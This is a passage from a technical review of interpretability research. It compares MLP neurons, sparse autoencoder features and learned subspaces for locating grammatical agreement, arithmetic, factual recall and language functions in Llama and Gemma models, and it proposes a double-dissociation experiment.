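RelP gave better circuits than integrated gradients in almost every setting. Circuits of MLP neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. Circuits of SAE features improved only slightly for the MLP output and not at all for the residual stream, so the gap between neurons and features closed. Part of the apparent advantage of SAE features therefore came from the scoring method.

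The comparison favored the features by counting each reconstruction error, a vector of 4,096 numbers, as a single unit in a circuit. There were also more features to choose from than neurons. But Llama Scope is only one set of dictionaries, and a better set might give smaller circuits.

Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the 200 units probably contain fewer than 200 different neurons. In the template with "near the cars", for example, one neuron in layer 19 is among the most important at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". Neurons outside the circuit stay at their average activations on the task's sentences. This preserves whatever those sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to supply the information that distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one.

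MLP neurons keep their advantage over the model's other coordinates even without matched sentence pairs. Arora and colleagues repeated the selection with only the original sentences, using zero in place of the activation on the altered sentence. MLP neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other kinds of unit, whether they set the remaining units to their average or to zero when testing the circuits.

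The results for Gemma 2 are similar, though the evidence that neurons match SAE features is a little weaker. In the 2-billion-parameter model, MLP neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did. Their circuits were also substantially smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model. Neurons came close to SAE features in both models. In the smaller model, it made little difference whether the SAE dictionary had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

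These experiments show that neurons can describe one grammatical behaviour about as compactly as SAE features can, but not that the neurons are specialized for it. Arora and colleagues did not ablate the agreement circuit while the model did arithmetic, so the same 200 neurons could also be important for other tasks.

### What the agreement neurons respond to

Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 units for the template with "near the cars". At the subject and the word after it, the important neurons are generally in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At the last word, they are in the late layers and affect the form of the verb. A search restricted to the last token, such as Han and colleagues', would find only the second group.

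Several of the neurons respond to grammar in more than one language. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in English and Russian, and one in layer 29 fires before forms of "to be" in English, Italian and Dutch. The automatic description of the layer 17 neuron mentions words for qualities or categories but not plurals, so someone who relied on these descriptions could overlook a grammatical neuron.

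Shilov and colleagues found neurons for agreement in the same model without using sentence pairs. One of their communities has nine neurons in nine layers and selects "is" or "are" after "there". With the prompt "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the model normally gives "are" a probability of nearly 1. After they ablated the nine neurons, the most likely continuation was "is", with a probability of 0.65. Another nine neurons, all in the first seven layers, detect the plural ending "-s". Agreement can thus depend on a few neurons even when researchers have not designed the prompts to isolate it.

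### Cities, states and capitals

A question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had traced these steps in another model with cross-layer transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate the model's MLPs using sparse features. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions to test whether they could trace the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

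For the Dallas question, RelP identified 257 important neurons. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which correspond to the groups of features in the earlier study: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's preferred answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, led the model to name the capital of a different state.

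Rescaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal value was enough to change the preferred answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that a single neuron can control one step of an answer.

The evidence for the six groups is weaker. The researchers chose both the neurons and the multiplier by hand for a single example, and with 257 neurons available, they could easily have picked 23 that fit the earlier explanation. Applying the same multipliers to random groups from the remaining 234 would show how much the choice of neurons matters.

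### Addition

The study also tests arithmetic on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, Arora and colleagues looked for a neuron whose attribution score separates sums ending in that digit from the others. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random sum ending in the digit gets a higher score than a random sum that doesn't. A useless neuron has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1, or 0 if sums ending in the digit get the lower scores.

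For each of the ten digits, some neurons had an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The control was a search for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers other than 10. For divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the AUROC stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the search does not find a neuron for every arbitrary property of a sum.

A neuron can track the last digit of a sum without being specialized for addition. One neuron in layer 28 contributes almost exclusively when the sum ends in 7 (AUROC 0.99), but its automatically generated description is about dates. In the examples given, it is active on the first three digits of years like 2017 and 1797, just before the final 7. It may therefore promote a 7 in any context, though it would look like an addition neuron if tested only on sums.

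### Neurons for particular languages

Arora and colleagues asked the same model for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. They looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the language, the word or the word's scale, such as temperature.

Hundreds of neurons distinguish the languages, but only tens distinguish the words or scales. The language neurons occur throughout the model and are most common in the final layers. The word neurons are in the early and middle layers, and the scale neurons are only in the middle layers. This pattern fits the idea that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that several languages share. No single neuron controls the language of the answer, and no neuron represents "opposite" in all cases.

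Unlike the neurons that LAPE selects, which need only be active in one language, these neurons contribute to the answer. One in the last layer had an average attribution of 24 per cent on Hindi prompts and zero on all others. But each language had only six prompts, so a neuron that contributed to the answer on five of them and on none in other languages would already have an AUROC of 0.92. For languages with their own script, such a neuron may also promote the script's characters, as Verma and colleagues found for many units selected by LAPE.

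### A benchmark for locating variables

The agreement experiments compare neurons with SAE features but leave out learned subspaces. In *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared all three in the residual stream. They call any coordinate of a hidden vector a "neuron", so their results concern residual-stream coordinates, not MLP neurons.

The first part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. The second part tests methods for finding where an activation holds one variable of a proposed algorithm. Its score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps between two prompts after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

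For two-digit addition, the variable is whether a 1 is carried. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, while 30 + 47 does not. If the experimenter replaces only the carry value in the first sum with the one from the second, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

For multiple-choice questions, the two variables are the position of the right answer and its letter. Suppose the first question labels its options A to D, the second labels them W to Z, and the right answer to the second is option 2, X. Swapping in the second question's position should make the model answer B to the first question, and swapping in its letter should make the model answer X. Mueller and colleagues used this test on simple questions about the colours of objects and on school science questions from the ARC dataset.

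The last task concerns facts about cities. An intervention on a city's continent should change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of" but leave the country and language unchanged. Half of the tests require a change and half require none, so replacing the whole vector passes only about half.

Mueller and colleagues compared five choices of what to swap:

- the whole vector
- a selection of its coordinates
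- a selection of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most
- a selection of SAE features
- a subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS)

For coordinates, components and features, they used the same training procedure to decide which ones to swap. It learns from examples of the predicted answers. DAS learns from the same examples but uses them to construct the directions themselves. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

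| Variable | Whole vector | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | DAS subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, colours | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Answer position, colours | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Answer letter, science | 68 (100) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Answer position, science | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
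| Carried 1 | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |
| Continent | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| Country | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Language | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |

DAS has the highest layer average for every variable. On average, it scores about 6 points higher than coordinates, which score about 7 points higher than SAE features. The pattern is similar in Gemma 2 2B, although coordinates and SAE features differ little there for facts about cities. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that DAS also had the highest accuracy on two earlier benchmarks of this kind.

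The best-layer scores for the answer letter are of little use for comparing neurons, features and subspaces. In some layer, the vector at the last token contains the answer and little else that matters, so swapping the whole vector works as well as swapping any more carefully chosen part of it. The position of the answer is a better test because the experimenter has to separate it from the letter.

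### How to read the benchmark

Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions not aligned with single coordinates are generally better units, but that coordinates are a strong baseline. The strength of this baseline is surprising, since nothing in the architecture makes residual-stream coordinates special, but it fits de Varda and colleagues' finding that these coordinates partly align with features.

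The score is not evidence that single coordinates are specialized, because it does not depend on how many coordinates the procedure selects. If a variable lay along a direction with equal weight on all 4,096 coordinates, swapping half of them would move the variable halfway to its new value, which might be enough to change some answers. To show that a few coordinates carry the variable, the benchmark would have to report scores for selections of a fixed size.

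The low scores of SAE features also have more than one possible explanation. The dictionaries may have failed to learn the relevant variables, or may have split each of them into many features. Some of the information may also be in the reconstruction error, which swapping features would leave unchanged. Mueller and colleagues used Llama Scope and the corresponding dictionaries for Gemma, so the result applies mainly to those.

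DAS has an advantage because it is trained to maximize the same score the benchmark uses to rank it, and it can choose any direction. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat it as a standard for judging methods that learn features without labels. Makelov and colleagues showed that a subspace fitted this way can also work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, although this is less likely in the residual stream.

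No method located the carried 1 convincingly. In Gemma, which reads numbers digit by digit, the scores were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found in the instruction-tuned version of Llama make the first explanation plausible. Some track the exact last digit of the sum, and others seem to track its approximate size. A model that combined "about 40" with "ends in 2" could answer 42 without representing a carry. A low score for neurons, features or subspaces can therefore mean that the researcher proposed the wrong algorithm.

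### Later results on the benchmark

In 2025, a workshop invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team entered the part on locating variables, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the other uses only the function tanh. The table compares them with DAS in Llama 3.1 8B, again averaged over layers:

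| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Answer letter, colours | 94 | not tested | 95 |
| Answer position, colours | 77 | not tested | 81 |
| Carried 1 | 54 | 53 | not tested |

The improvement is large for facts about cities, small for multiple-choice questions and absent for addition. Arad and colleagues caution that a nonlinear method can be flexible enough to learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for further checks before concluding that the model uses these features. On cities, the simpler extension did as well as the more flexible one, so the gain there evidently didn't come from the extra flexibility.

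The circuit part of the benchmark measures the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. Random circuits in Llama 3.1 8B score 0.74. When Arora and colleagues added RelP, it scored 0.08 on average, compared with 0.08 for simple attribution patching on edges and 0.10 for the main version of integrated gradients. These circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, so RelP's large advantage for single neurons does not seem to carry over to coarser parts.

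Measuring circuit size differently could also change the ranking. Mueller and colleagues count a component as all of its outgoing edges. Circuits selected component by component do poorly by this measure, probably because each component uses up so much of the permitted size.

### Comparisons with supervised probes and steering

Two other papers compare SAE features with simpler methods that use labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compares probes fitted to a few SAE features with probes fitted directly to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares methods for steering, in which the experimenter adds a direction to the activations to make the model write about a chosen concept. The direction can be that of an SAE feature or one computed from labelled examples of the concept.

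Arora and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries. Mueller and colleagues consider their result consistent with *AxBench*, where SAEs performed poorly against simple baselines.

These comparisons put SAEs at a disadvantage because the researcher knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it. An SAE learns its features without labels and can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. The results are evidence against using SAE features to locate a known function when labels are available, but much weaker evidence about whether SAEs are useful for discovering unknown functions.

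Neither probing nor steering tests specialization, because a probe can succeed with information that the model does not use, and steering along a direction can change the model's output even if the model does not normally use that direction.

### The comparisons side by side

The table summarizes what each comparison holds equal. All the results are for Llama 3.1 8B, except in the last row.

| Grain | Labels needed | What is matched | Result | Source |
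|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons and MLP-output coordinates | Right and wrong verbs | Task, attribution method, ablation | Neuron circuits about 100 times smaller | Arora and colleagues |
| MLP neurons and SAE features | Right and wrong verbs | Task, attribution method, ablation; not the number of candidates | Circuits of about equal size with RelP | Arora and colleagues |
| Residual-stream coordinates and SAE features | Predicted answers, to select units | Site, task, selection procedure; not the number selected | Coordinates about 7 points better | Mueller and colleagues |
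| Residual-stream coordinates and DAS subspaces | Predicted answers, to select units or learn directions | Site, task; not the freedom to fit | Subspaces about 6 points better | Mueller and colleagues |
| DAS subspaces and nonlinear extensions | Predicted answers, to learn directions | Task, score | Extensions 8 to 12 points better on cities, no better on the carried 1 | Arad and colleagues |
| SAE features and supervised probes or steering | Examples of the concept | Concept to detect or promote; not the use of labels in training | Supervised methods often better | Studies cited by Arora and colleagues |

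The first three results suggest that SAE features have no general advantage over a model's own units if the researcher picks a suitable site and a good method for selecting those units. The fourth suggests that fitted directions can still do better than single coordinates. These results are compatible because an SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations, while DAS learns them from the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

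### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons tests whether two functions depend on different parts of a model. Mueller and colleagues come closest to comparing neurons, features and subspaces together, but their variables, such as the position and letter of an answer, belong to a single task. Saha and colleagues did test for double dissociations with units and subspaces, but only in recurrent networks and without SAE features. None of the three studies includes a contrast localizer.

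A suitable experiment could compare MLP neurons, SAE features and subspaces on subject-verb agreement and addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers 96 per cent of the benchmark's addition problems correctly. The MLP output would be a convenient site because all three can be described by directions there.

The experimenter would give every method the same prompt pairs and the same number of dimensions per layer, say ten. A contrast localizer would choose the ten neurons whose activation differs most between the two prompts of a pair, and RelP would choose the ten with the greatest estimated effect. RelP could choose ten SAE features this way too, and a method like that of Saha and colleagues would fit a ten-dimensional subspace for each task. The experimenter would then replace each selection with its average, leave the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, and measure both abilities on new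 prompts.

The double-dissociation index would put all four methods on one scale. Each would need a control lesion that changes the MLP output by the same amount, to rule out the effects of outliers. The subspaces would also need a control with shuffled labels, since they can fit chance patterns most easily. A second pair of tasks that share most of their computation, such as adding two numbers and adding three, would show whether any method finds a separation where there should be none.
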